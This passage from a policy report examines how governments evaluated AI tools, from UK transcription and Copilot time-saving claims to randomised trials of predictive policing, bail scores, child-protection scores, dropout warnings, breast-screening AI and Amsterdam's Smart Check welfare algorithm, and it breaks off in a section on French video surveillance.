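The Department for Business and Trade kept its version but changed it, and had renamed it DBT Assist by February 2026, according to *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026). Users now chose a program for a particular job, such as checking a submission to ministers or finding information about a company, instead of starting with a blank chat. Dennen and Chernbumroong attribute the change to two years of work with users. Their evidence that it helped is a policy adviser's comment that the submissions checker saved "valuable time".

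*Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), a 53-page evaluation from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, came out on 28 September 2026, about 18 months after the trial ended. It covers the tool's benefits and challenges, and staff attitudes to AI. By the time it was published, the original code had been out of service for nine months, and in July the new department had replaced the one that ran the trial.

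Staff may have seen the results long before publication and used them to redesign the tool. Other departments deciding in 2025 whether to build or buy an assistant could read Laing's account of the early outcomes but not the evaluation. The results also concern the general tool of early 2025, so they are weak evidence about the specialised programs that replaced it.

### Transcription in the probation service

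Transcription tools should be easier to evaluate than general assistants because they do one job. Justice Transcribe records meetings between probation officers and the offenders they supervise, and produces a transcript and a summary. During the pilot, the Ministry of Justice reported a 75% reduction in note-taking time and a staff rating of 4.5 out of 5. In October 2025 it announced that 1,000 probation officers would receive the tool (So, 2025, *UK justice ministry to implement AI-powered transcription tool for offender conversations*).

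The ministry has since published two estimates of the time the tool saves. The first, in the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), covers the period from 7 October 2025 to 12 February 2026:

150,000 meetings × 10 minutes = 25,000 hours

The Ministry of Justice repeated the calculation in August 2026, with data up to 29 July:

1,200,000 meetings × 10 minutes = 200,000 hours

The meeting counts come from the software's records. The ministry calls the ten minutes saved per meeting a "broad operational assumption" and describes the totals as illustrative only. The totals do not account for meeting length or summary quality. The estimated saving grew eightfold because the number of meetings did, and it would have grown by the same amount if the summaries had become worse and officers had spent twice as long correcting them.

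Politicians left out these qualifications when they used the figures. The Ministry of Justice's *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI* quotes David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, as saying that trials of the tool had saved 25,000 hours. ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* quotes Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, as saying of the cross-government Copilot trial that AI tools "are saving civil servants time every day". Both statements may be true, but Lammy presented an assumption as a measured result, and Kyle did the same with users' estimates.

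In October 2026, the National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* presented Justice Transcribe as a practical example for other public bodies. The case study, the first in a series on productivity, describes how the ministry and the prison and probation service tested, introduced and evaluated the tool, and draws lessons from each stage. Its purpose is to help managers introduce similar changes, not to audit whether a claimed saving is real.

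The ministry could have measured the saving directly by comparing how long officers with the tool and officers still waiting for it took to complete their notes after a meeting. A second officer could have checked a sample of notes against the recordings. Accuracy matters because probation officers use their notes to judge the risk an offender poses, and Ontario's test of medical note-taking tools showed that AI summaries can contain invented statements.

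The courts use a related tool, Judicial Transcribe, for hearings. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* describes the tool's pilots as successful and says it is now used throughout the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, where it speeds up the preparation of decisions. But in March 2026, when a member of parliament asked for an estimate of the time saved by AI transcription of hearings, the justice minister Sarah Sackman replied that the department had not published one for the court system (Sackman, 2026, *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*).

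### From minutes to money

Departments often convert minutes into money to justify buying a tool. Suppose an hour of a civil servant's time costs £30, including pension contributions and overheads, and that people work 220 days a year. A saving of 26 minutes a day is then worth

26 × 220 / 60 × £30 = £2,860 per person per year

For 20,000 licences, that comes to £57.2 million. This assumes that everyone with a licence saves as much time as the survey respondents, and that every minute saved produces something of value. The next table relaxes these assumptions one at a time. The first adjustment uses the cross-government trial's adoption rate, and the other three are guesses that a department could replace with its own data.

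| Adjustment | Assumption | Minutes saved per licence per day | Value per licence per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone saves 26 minutes | 26 | £2,860 |
| Unused licences | 20% of licence holders save nothing | 20.8 | £2,288 |
| Non-response | Users who did not answer the survey save half as much | 15 | £1,650 |
| Checking time | Checking takes 3 minutes that users did not count | 12 | £1,320 |
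| Time not turned into output | Half of the remaining time produces nothing extra | 6 | £660 |

The adjustment for non-response has the largest effect on the number of minutes after the one for output. With 4,000 of the 20,000 licences unused and 7,115 people answering the survey, 8,885 users did not respond. If they saved 13 minutes each, the average over all licences would be

(7,115 × 26 + 8,885 × 13) / 20,000 = 15 minutes

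Nobody knows whether the 13-minute figure is right. The average would still be 20.8 minutes if the users who did not respond saved as much time as those who did, but about 9 if they saved none. A department could narrow this range cheaply by phoning a hundred of the non-respondents.

Checking time varies by task. At the Department for Business and Trade, people said they spent less time than usual checking in 51% of cases where Copilot wrote an email, but more time in 30% of cases where it helped with a presentation. Some users may already have subtracted checking time from their estimates, in which case the three minutes in the table count it twice.

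The last adjustment has the least evidence. In the Department for Work and Pensions' survey, 89% of users who described what they did with the saved time said they used it for other work tasks. This suggests they did not waste it, but it does not show how much more they got done or whether the extra work was worth £30 an hour.

At £660 per licence, the total benefit from 20,000 licences falls to £13.2 million, less than a quarter of the original figure. The tool might still be worth buying. If a licence, training and support together cost £400 a year, the department would need to gain only 3.6 useful minutes a day from each user to cover the cost. An assistant like Copilot can therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if users greatly exaggerate the time they save.

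Saving £13.2 million of staff time does not free the same amount in the department's budget. Six minutes a day for 20,000 people is 2,000 hours, or about a day's work for 270 full-time staff. The department can't employ 270 fewer people, because the time is spread in small amounts across thousands of jobs. It gains money only if it can reduce overtime, leave some posts unfilled or handle more cases with the same staff. It could check its own records for those changes a year later.

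The Department for Business and Trade's August 2025 evaluation of M365 Copilot contains no value-for-money results. A month later, Thomas and Woolgar (2025) wrote in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* that this work was still under way.

Departments may also need a financial case before they have any results. Malmqvist and Barber (2026), in *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning*, describe a tool that finds personal information in planning applications so that council staff can remove it before publication. They built a preliminary model of the possible savings and used it to persuade councils to take part. Four councils began a pilot in autumn 2025.

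The published results come from an earlier test on 440 documents in a controlled setting, where the median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35. The system found 97% of names and 92% of signatures. Malmqvist and Barber state that none of these figures reflect live use. If the councils later compare the forecast with live results, they will need to account for any personal details that staff publish by mistake, because it would not take many complaints to outweigh the 30 seconds saved on each document.

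### What self-reported savings are good for

Despite these weaknesses, there is a good case for surveying users. Surveys cost little and can produce results within weeks, while a trial with objective measures may take months. Speed is useful because the tools keep changing. Microsoft added new features to Copilot and renamed one of its apps during the three-month cross-government trial.

Users can also report benefits that administrative records do not contain. At the Department for Business and Trade, staff with conditions such as dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder were more satisfied with Copilot than other staff. A user with a hearing disability said that it made meetings less tiring because missing a sentence no longer mattered so much. An average of minutes saved would not show such benefits, which might justify licences for some staff even if the department decided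 against licences for all.

Negative feedback from users is especially informative because people who volunteer for a trial usually hope it will succeed. If they report that scheduling takes longer with the tool, the department should take that seriously. A department can also learn from almost any survey that people have stopped using a tool, or that they do not know whether the rules allow them to enter sensitive information.

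Positive reports from users are harder to interpret, because users have to compare their experience with what would have happened without the tool, and they may not notice a decline in quality. Data analysis looked like a clear success in the diaries, but the observed tasks suggest that such reports can mislead a department even about which tasks suit the tool. Larger samples do not correct this bias. If users overestimate the time they save by ten minutes on average, a survey of 7,000 people will give a more precise estimate that is still about ten minutes too high.

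An AI tool can save its user time without helping colleagues. An official who writes a briefing in half the time but makes it twice as long has moved some of the work to its readers. A survey of Copilot users would record only the time the official saved.

Self-reports are therefore good enough for deciding whether to continue a pilot and which tasks to test properly, but they are a poor basis for claims about productivity or a budget for tens of thousands of licences. The evaluation method matters more if a department plans to cut posts in expectation of savings than if it can easily cancel the licences.

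A randomised trial with blind scoring need not be expensive, because a department with fewer licences than applicants can allocate them by lottery. If the time people take on a set task typically varies by an hour around the average, 300 people in each group would usually be enough to detect an average difference of about 14 minutes. The Department for Business and Trade randomly assigned about 300 licences.

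## Randomised and other controlled studies of public-sector algorithms

Researchers have run randomised trials of AI office assistants and of tools that help officials make decisions about people. They have compared police districts, court cases, jobseekers, families and patients with and without an algorithm's advice. Two child protection tools seem to have reduced harm to children, and radiologists with AI support found more breast cancers. Several other tools had no clear effect on the problem they were meant to reduce, though some predicted it well.

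### Crime forecasts and patrol cars

In 2012, the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested whether forecasts of property crime worked better than ordinary crime maps. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), by the American research institute RAND, describes this as the first published randomised trial of predictive policing. The trial covered six districts, paired by their crime trends, with one district in each pair randomly assigned to receive the forecasts.

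A statistical model estimated the probability of at least one property crime in the next month for each 400-by-400-foot square. Officers in the three forecast districts used paid overtime to patrol squares where that probability was at least 40%. The other three districts also ran overtime patrols, but sent them to places where crimes had recently clustered. Since both groups had extra patrols, the comparison was a fair test of what the forecasts added.

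RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the forecast districts than in the control districts. During the first four months, property crime in two of the forecast districts fell by a statistically significant 35% compared with their controls, but the drop did not last. Those two districts shared a command that put in about 2,030 officer hours per district, compared with 1,172 in the third. Monthly effort fell by more than 60% over the trial, and the planning meetings that should have kept tactics consistent never took place. The early drop may therefore reflect more intensive policing rather than good forecasts. Picking out the best districts and months afterwards also tends to exaggerate an effect.

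The trial covered only six districts, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. RAND also suggests that the forecasts may have added too little to ordinary crime maps to make a difference. The predicted hot spots changed so little that analysts needed to run the model only once a month.

A larger trial in Philadelphia tested different ways of responding to a forecast. Chance assigned 20 police districts to four groups. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, a summary on a US Department of Justice website, describes the software, called HunchLab, and the patrol tactics:

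- In the first group, officers heard about the predicted areas at roll call.
- In the second, a marked police car patrolled the predicted areas.
- In the third, officers patrolled them in an unmarked car, often in plain clothes.
- In the fourth, officers worked as usual without the software.

With the marked car, property crime in the predicted areas was 31% lower than expected. No other tactic produced a meaningful reduction. The trial had too little statistical power to confirm this result because the areas were so small and crimes so rare. The researchers first doubted that the effect was large enough to show in district totals, but concluded from a later analysis that it probably was.

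Telling officers about the forecast without assigning a dedicated car had no measurable effect. It is also unclear how much the forecast helped the officers in marked cars, because no group sent a marked car to ordinary hot spots. In Shreveport, a comparison of that kind found no difference.

More favourable results came from weaker or less independent studies. Mohler et al. (2015) found that their forecasts predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a police analyst did. According to R Street Institute's *What works in American policing*, the study also found a modest reduction in crime, but several of its authors had a financial stake in PredPol, the company that sold the software. Atlanta piloted PredPol in two zones in 2013. Crime fell by 8% and 9% in those zones and rose in the others, and the police extended the software to the whole city. A comparison with other zones is better than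 none, but results from two zones that the police chose are weak evidence for a citywide purchase.

In 2013 Chicago's police piloted a list of 426 people whom a model rated most likely to be involved in gun violence, and gave the names to local commanders. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, in *Predictions put into practice*, matched people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one.

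Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list, which was meant for prevention, to find suspects for unsolved shootings. Matching cannot rule out differences between the two groups that the data did not capture. Even so, the study identified a side effect that would have looked like a success in a test of the model's accuracy, because an arrest for a shooting would seem to confirm the prediction.

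### Advice that judges and caseworkers could ignore

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a score that many American courts use, rates the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses nine factors, mainly age and criminal history, and excludes race and gender.

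*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of the score. A court employee numbered cases in order of arrival, and the number determined whether the judge saw the score, so the allocation was as good as random. Case assignment ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. In the 1,891 cases analysed, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did after release.

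A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), compared the judge's decisions with and without the score. The recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and following them automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge made. One likely reason is that the score mostly summarised facts the judge already had, such as the defendant's age and criminal record.

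The same judge handled cases with and without the score, which may have hidden part of the score's effect. A judge who learns from the score that missed court dates matter a lot may apply that lesson to every case, which would shrink the difference between the two groups even if the tool had changed the judge's thinking. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate additional judges with different habits and showed that such responses can shift a trial's estimate of a tool's effect.

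The research team also ran a trial of the score in four Utah counties, described in *Triage Score* (2026), where judges made the first decision from an electronic file without a live hearing. The researchers obtained the documents the judges saw, including the police officer's account of the arrest, so they can study what judges knew besides the score. At a live hearing, a defendant's manner or a lawyer's remark may influence the decision without leaving any record.

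An earlier Swiss trial, reported in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009), tested software that predicted how each unemployed person would fare after each available programme, such as a training course, and suggested the best one. Within the pilot employment offices, half of the caseworkers were randomly assigned to receive the predictions. They kept full discretion and largely ignored the predictions.

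That result is little evidence of whether the predictions were any good. If caseworkers in both groups chose the same programmes, their clients' later employment could not show what would have happened if they had followed the advice. The result does show whether giving caseworkers this software would change anything, which is what a department would need to know in practice. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner concluded that caseworkers would need stronger incentives to use it. Forcing them to comply would have been a different intervention that needed its own trial.

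### Child protection: results from Colorado and Pennsylvania

The strongest evidence that a risk score can improve a social service comes from a large county in Colorado. Teams of about five social workers meet there each weekday to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They send an investigator in about 30% of cases, and many of the other families never learn that anyone reported them.

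Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a tool that scores each child from 1 to 20 based on the probability that the child will be placed in foster care within two years. A score of 1 means a probability below 0.5%, and a score of 20 means 48%. The model uses the family's past contact with child protection services but not the new allegation. Workers could have looked up nearly all of this information themselves.

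The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. It randomised households to determine whether the team could see the score, and a household stayed in the same group if it was reported again. An earlier trial in another agency had randomised teams and days instead, so a family could change groups when it was reported again. This makes the groups harder to compare, because families with repeated reports are common and are more likely to have had a score at some point.

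Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, which neither the tool's developers nor the social workers controlled. They combined six outcomes, including injuries, preventable emergency visits and diagnoses of maltreatment, into one index.

| Outcome | Effect of access to the score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index, all children | Down 0.050 standard deviations | Standard error 0.025, p = 0.046 |
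| Harm index, children reported in the trial's first year | Down 0.062 standard deviations | Standard error 0.029, p = 0.032 |
| Share of children in the worst 1% of the index | Down 0.88 percentage points | Standard error 0.31, p = 0.004 |

The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from a reduction of almost 0.10 to one of almost zero. The main estimate is about a tenth of the gap in harm between children placed in foster care during the trial and other children. Admissions for injuries fell by 21%. Grimon and Mills had specified the six outcomes in advance, but not how they would combine them, and they added the last two rows of the table later. These choices matter because the main result is so close to the usual 5% threshold for significance. The trial provides good evidence of a benefit, but the size of that benefit is uncertain.

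Workers with the tool investigated the same share of families overall as workers without it, and did not investigate high-scoring children more often, but their investigations shifted towards children who later proved to be at greater risk of harm. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved workers the effort of searching through a family's history, and that they paid more attention to what had changed. Workers with the tool also investigated Black children with low scores less often, without a detectable rise in harm. That finding is tentative because only about 4% of the children were Black.

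The county opened the tool to all families when the trial ended in March 2022. The decision turned out well, but the county made it before the full results on harm could have been available, because the hospital records in the study run to June 2022. Similar tools were already in use in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and Douglas County, Colorado.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services for them, but changed little for other children. Fewer reports of maltreatment followed, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

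Later reports are a weaker measure than hospital records because they depend on who is watching the child. When a child moves to a foster home, the carers change and the old neighbours no longer see the child. Some of the drop in reports may reflect the move itself, which protects a child who was in danger but seriously harms one who was not. Together, the two trials suggest that risk scores can help in child protection, although workers in one trial used them in almost the opposite way to workers in the other.

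### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin's schools

Wisconsin evaluated its Dropout Early Warning System much later. From 2012 to 2023, the system gave schools risk scores for pupils in grades six to nine, based on more than 40 characteristics. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools received no guidelines on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded how they responded.

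Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, analysed nearly a decade of data. Schools throughout the state had been using the system for years, so it was too late to withhold it from a random group. They used a method called regression discontinuity, which takes advantage of the cut-offs between risk categories:

1. The system predicts each pupil's chance of graduating and labels the pupil as low, moderate or high risk.
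2. Researchers select pupils just above and just below a cut-off. If the cut-off were 80%, for example, pupils with predictions of 79% and 81% would be almost alike but have different labels.
3. They wait until those pupils should have finished school, and compare the graduation rates.
4. If the riskier label led schools to give effective help, the graduation rate should be higher than expected on that side of the cut-off.

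The system ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. Being labelled higher-risk may have raised graduation by a single-digit percentage, but Perdomo and colleagues could not rule out that it had no effect. The method also measures the label's effect only on pupils near a cut-off, so the estimate would miss the effect of a teacher helping a pupil with a very low score, far from any cut-off.

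An accurate prediction improves an outcome only if it tells someone something new, that person acts on it, and the action works. Suppose a district has 1,000 pupils, 100 of whom will drop out. A tool correctly identifies 70 of the 100, but teachers were already worried about 50 of those. The school offers extra support to half of the 20 new names, and the support keeps one in five of them in school:

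20 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2 additional graduates

The tool identified 70% of future dropouts but prevented only 2% of dropouts. A perfect tool would identify 50 pupils whom teachers had missed and, with the same support, produce five more graduates instead of two. Doubling the success rate of the support would help almost as much, producing four more graduates without any change to the software.

Effects this small are also hard to measure. In this example, the graduation rate rises from 90.0% to 90.2%, a rise that a study of a few thousand pupils could not distinguish from chance. A department may therefore find no effect because its tool is useless, or because its study was too small to detect a modest gain.

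More fundamentally, Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could target help just as efficiently without individual scores, because a pupil's school and district carry so much information about the risk of dropping out. The state could instead give extra money to the schools with the most dropouts. This would miss some at-risk pupils in successful schools, but it would avoid labelling children, and schools could spend the money on things that benefit a whole class.

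Warnings can still help when schools know how to act on them. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites a 2017 experiment by Faria and colleagues, in which early warning systems helped reduce chronic absence and course failure. The schools also adopted a routine for assigning pupils to support and checking their progress. Attendance is easier to change than graduation, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

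### Breast screening: trials before national use

Health services have gone furthest in testing AI before adopting it nationally. In many European countries, two radiologists examine every screening mammogram (breast X-ray). AI could take over part of this work, but fewer than 1% of the images show signs of cancer, so even large trials depend on a small number of cases.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

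The researchers published the results in stages. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first analysis covered 80,033 women and served as a safety check. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the control group (p = 0.052), so there was no sign that AI was causing them to miss cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in the full trial, the rates were 6.4 with AI and 5.0 in the control group, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

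Finding more cancers does not always benefit patients, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after the screening found nothing. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

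| Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (95% CI 1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (95% CI 1.42 to 2.15) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, or about 11 fewer cases, in a comparison of two groups of about 53,000 women each. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial did not prove a reduction. It was designed to show that AI was "non-inferior", which the researchers had defined in advance as increasing interval cancers by less than 20%. The upper limit of 18% meets that standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reported the 12% as an established reduction.

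Non-inferiority may be enough for a health service short of radiologists. If AI is about as safe and cuts the reading by 44%, the service can use the time for patients who need treatment. However, the trial took place in one country's screening programme, and services elsewhere may have different equipment, radiologists and patients.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's software on 115,973 old mammograms from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The software detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, with slightly more false alarms. Researchers then ran it alongside live screening at 12 sites, without letting it influence decisions. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold for flagging a mammogram.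 A service that had relied on the test with old images would have discovered this only after the software was in use on real patients.

Britain is now running its own trial, called EDITH, before deciding on national use. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, describes a plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. Instead of assigning individual women, the researchers randomly assign whole clinic days to one of three methods:

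- Two human experts read each image, as they do now.
- One human expert reads each image, and AI then looks for cancers that the expert missed.
- AI first rates each image, after which one expert reads those with a low rating and two read those with a high one.

Human experts make the final decision in all three groups. Each centre uses one approved AI tool, assigned at random, so the trial can also compare products.

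The researchers set their criteria before the first woman took part. They will consider an improvement in detection meaningful if AI finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and they will accept at most two more recalls for further tests per 1,000. Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year, so a method that just met both thresholds would find about 2,100 more cancers and recall about 4,200 more women.

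The UK government announced the trial in February 2025 in *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April as the starting date. The trial started late, in Cambridgeshire in November 2026. Recruitment will take three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

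*英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026), a Xinhua report, cites the University of Cambridge as saying that the NHS will change its procedures only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as current practice. The trial's main analysis will cover detection and recalls. Measuring interval cancers will require about three more years of follow-up, which could take until 2032. The NHS may therefore have to decide before it knows whether AI reduced the number of missed cancers, or wait until the tested software is several generations old.

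The trial costs about £10 million, or £15 per woman. That is modest for a decision about how to screen millions of people, but few departments could spend as much on testing one tool.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* compared women in Germany's routine screening programme whose radiologists used AI with women whose radiologists did not. The cancer detection rate was about 18% higher with AI. The study was large and reflects everyday practice, but radiologists chose when to use the software, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the groups.

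### Did the studies come before scaling?

The table compares the timing of each study with the use of the tool.

| Tool | Controlled study | Use of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss programme recommendations | Randomised trial within pilot offices | Pilot only |
| Shreveport crime forecasts | Randomised trial, 2012 | Pilot only |
| Chicago list | Matched comparison of the 2013 pilot | Police enlarged the list, then dropped it in 2019 |
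| Wisconsin dropout warnings | Regression discontinuity, 2023 | Statewide from 2012 to 2023 |
| Dane County court score | Randomised trial, 2017 to 2019 | Courts elsewhere already used it |
| Colorado child protection score | Randomised trial, 2020 to 2022 | County opened it to all families when the trial ended |
| Swedish breast screening AI | Randomised trial, 2021 to 2022 | Trial preceded any national decision |
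| British breast screening AI | Randomised trial from 2026 | Trial precedes any national decision |

In most of these cases, officials planned the evaluation while they could still withhold the tool from some people. In Wisconsin, where the evaluation came later, researchers had plenty of data but had to rely on small differences around a cut-off, and they had results only as the system's last year of use began or ended. Colorado's timing shows that the results of even an early trial may not guide the decision.

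These tools are not typical of government AI, because researchers tend to study tools whose owners cooperate, keep good records and accept the risk of an embarrassing result. The table therefore shows that controlled studies are possible, but it can't be used to estimate how often governments run them.

### How far the results apply elsewhere

Most of the trials were each confined to a single city, county or country. Grimon and Mills point out that the Dane County study evaluated only one judge. Another judge might rely heavily on the same score, and thousands more cases from the first judge's courtroom would not reveal this. The Colorado trial involved about 170 workers, but they made decisions in groups, which is normal in that state and less so elsewhere. Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved equity more in larger teams, so the benefit might be smaller in a county where one person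 decides alone.

Tools also change faster than trials can measure them. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. For interval cancers, the shares were almost equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The trial's results are therefore probably still a reasonable guide to the newer version, but a health service cannot assume the same for every update.

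Developers sometimes change what a tool predicts. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), Allegheny County's human services department explains that the first version of its child protection tool predicted both new reports and removals from home. Later versions kept the tool's name but predicted only removals, because people can report a family again for reasons other than serious abuse. A study of the first version is therefore weak evidence about the later ones.

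Publication bias is harder to assess. If 40 departments each tested a useless tool, about one would find a statistically significant benefit by chance, because the usual 5% threshold is split evenly between benefits and harms. If only that department published, readers would see one success and none of the other 39 results. Registering trials publicly before they begin lets readers see when results are missing, and the Colorado, Swedish and British trials are all registered. The disappointing results from Shreveport, Dane County and Switzerland were published, perhaps because outside researchers ran or evaluated those trials and had reasons to publish whatever they found. A supplier or department that tests its own tool has less reason to do so.

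Commercial and professional interests can also influence published studies. The tool's developer helped lead the research programme that included the Colorado trial, although the use of hospital records and advance registration limited the scope for choosing favourable results.

Low use of a tool weakens a trial in a way that evaluators can partly correct. In Colorado, teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. If the score had no effect in the other 27%, the effect where teams used it was larger than the average:

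0.05 / 0.73 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

A county that expects its workers to use the tool as often as Colorado's did should base its plans on the first figure, 0.05. The second figure is relevant only if managers can realistically increase use.

Staff are sometimes right to ignore a tool. Chouldechova (2022) and two co-authors studied a child protection hotline where a technical fault caused the software to show some workers incorrect risk scores. Workers' decisions moved closer to the tool's recommendations after it was introduced, but workers were more likely to override a recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about the family and apparently noticed that the score did not fit it. A department that measured success by how often staff followed the tool would have counted those corrections as failures.

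## What governments did after pilots ended

An evaluation can influence a decision only if officials have the results before they decide and are willing to act on them. Among six well-documented cases, only Amsterdam's welfare algorithm clearly ended because of its own pilot. In the others, the evidence was inconclusive, hardly existed or took years to have an effect.

### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

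When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to take over the first screening. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

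Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. An application that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

The city then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. To judge fairness, the city compared one figure across groups:

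false positive share = people wrongly flagged / everyone in the group

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that, for the original model, this share was 17.7% for people without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for Dutch people. The order reverses among only the people the model flagged, where it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the others. The city chose the first measure because needless investigations harm people, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly.

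To correct the bias, developers weighted past cases in the training data differently depending on whether the applicant had a Western nationality. The retrained model wrongly flagged applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities about equally often, and internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do, and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

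The live pilot ran in mid-2023 (June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, April to July according to the city's register entry) and covered almost 1,600 applications. The city required the model to treat applicants without bias and to detect problems better and more fairly than caseworkers. Neither investigation reports a numerical threshold for either requirement.

According to the journalists, Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than other applicants, the opposite of the pattern in the first test. Lighthouse Reports suggests the cut-off for flagging was too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have meant fewer flags,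 but it might not have removed the bias.

The evidence of bias is weaker than it sounds, because the pilot was small. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. Women would then be wrongly flagged 22% more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

The city's own project page on openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that the final evaluation, at the end of 2023, found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but could not determine whether the model discriminated. Lighthouse Reports analysed outcome data from the city, so its figures deserve more weight than the page's general summary. But neither account can establish whether the model did better than caseworkers would have, because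 it completely replaced their screening during the pilot and left no comparison group from the same months.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social policy in the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city estimated it had spent about €535,000.

By ending the pilot, the city protected applicants from a tool that might have been unfair, but returned them to a screening process that its own analysis had found to be biased. Groot Wassink said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", but the caseworkers did not have to meet the same standard. If the city had decided beforehand that the algorithm must be no worse than caseworkers for any group, and had kept some caseworkers screening as before, it could have compared the two directly.

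The public learned the full results in June 2025, about 19 months after the decision. The Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry was last changed in September 2025, but it contains no results and still includes the claim that the model can select applications better than a staff member.

### Algorithmic video surveillance in France

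France set an end date and required an evaluation by law before its trial of AI video surveillance began. A law of May 2023 allowed police, transport operators and municipalities to use software that analyses live camera images at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. The software looked for eight kinds of situation, such as an abandoned bag or a person on railway tracks, and alerted an operator, who decided what to do. The law excluded facial recognition. It set the trial to end on 31 March 2025 and required the government to send parliament an evaluation three months earlier.

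The attraction was obvious. France's national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them.

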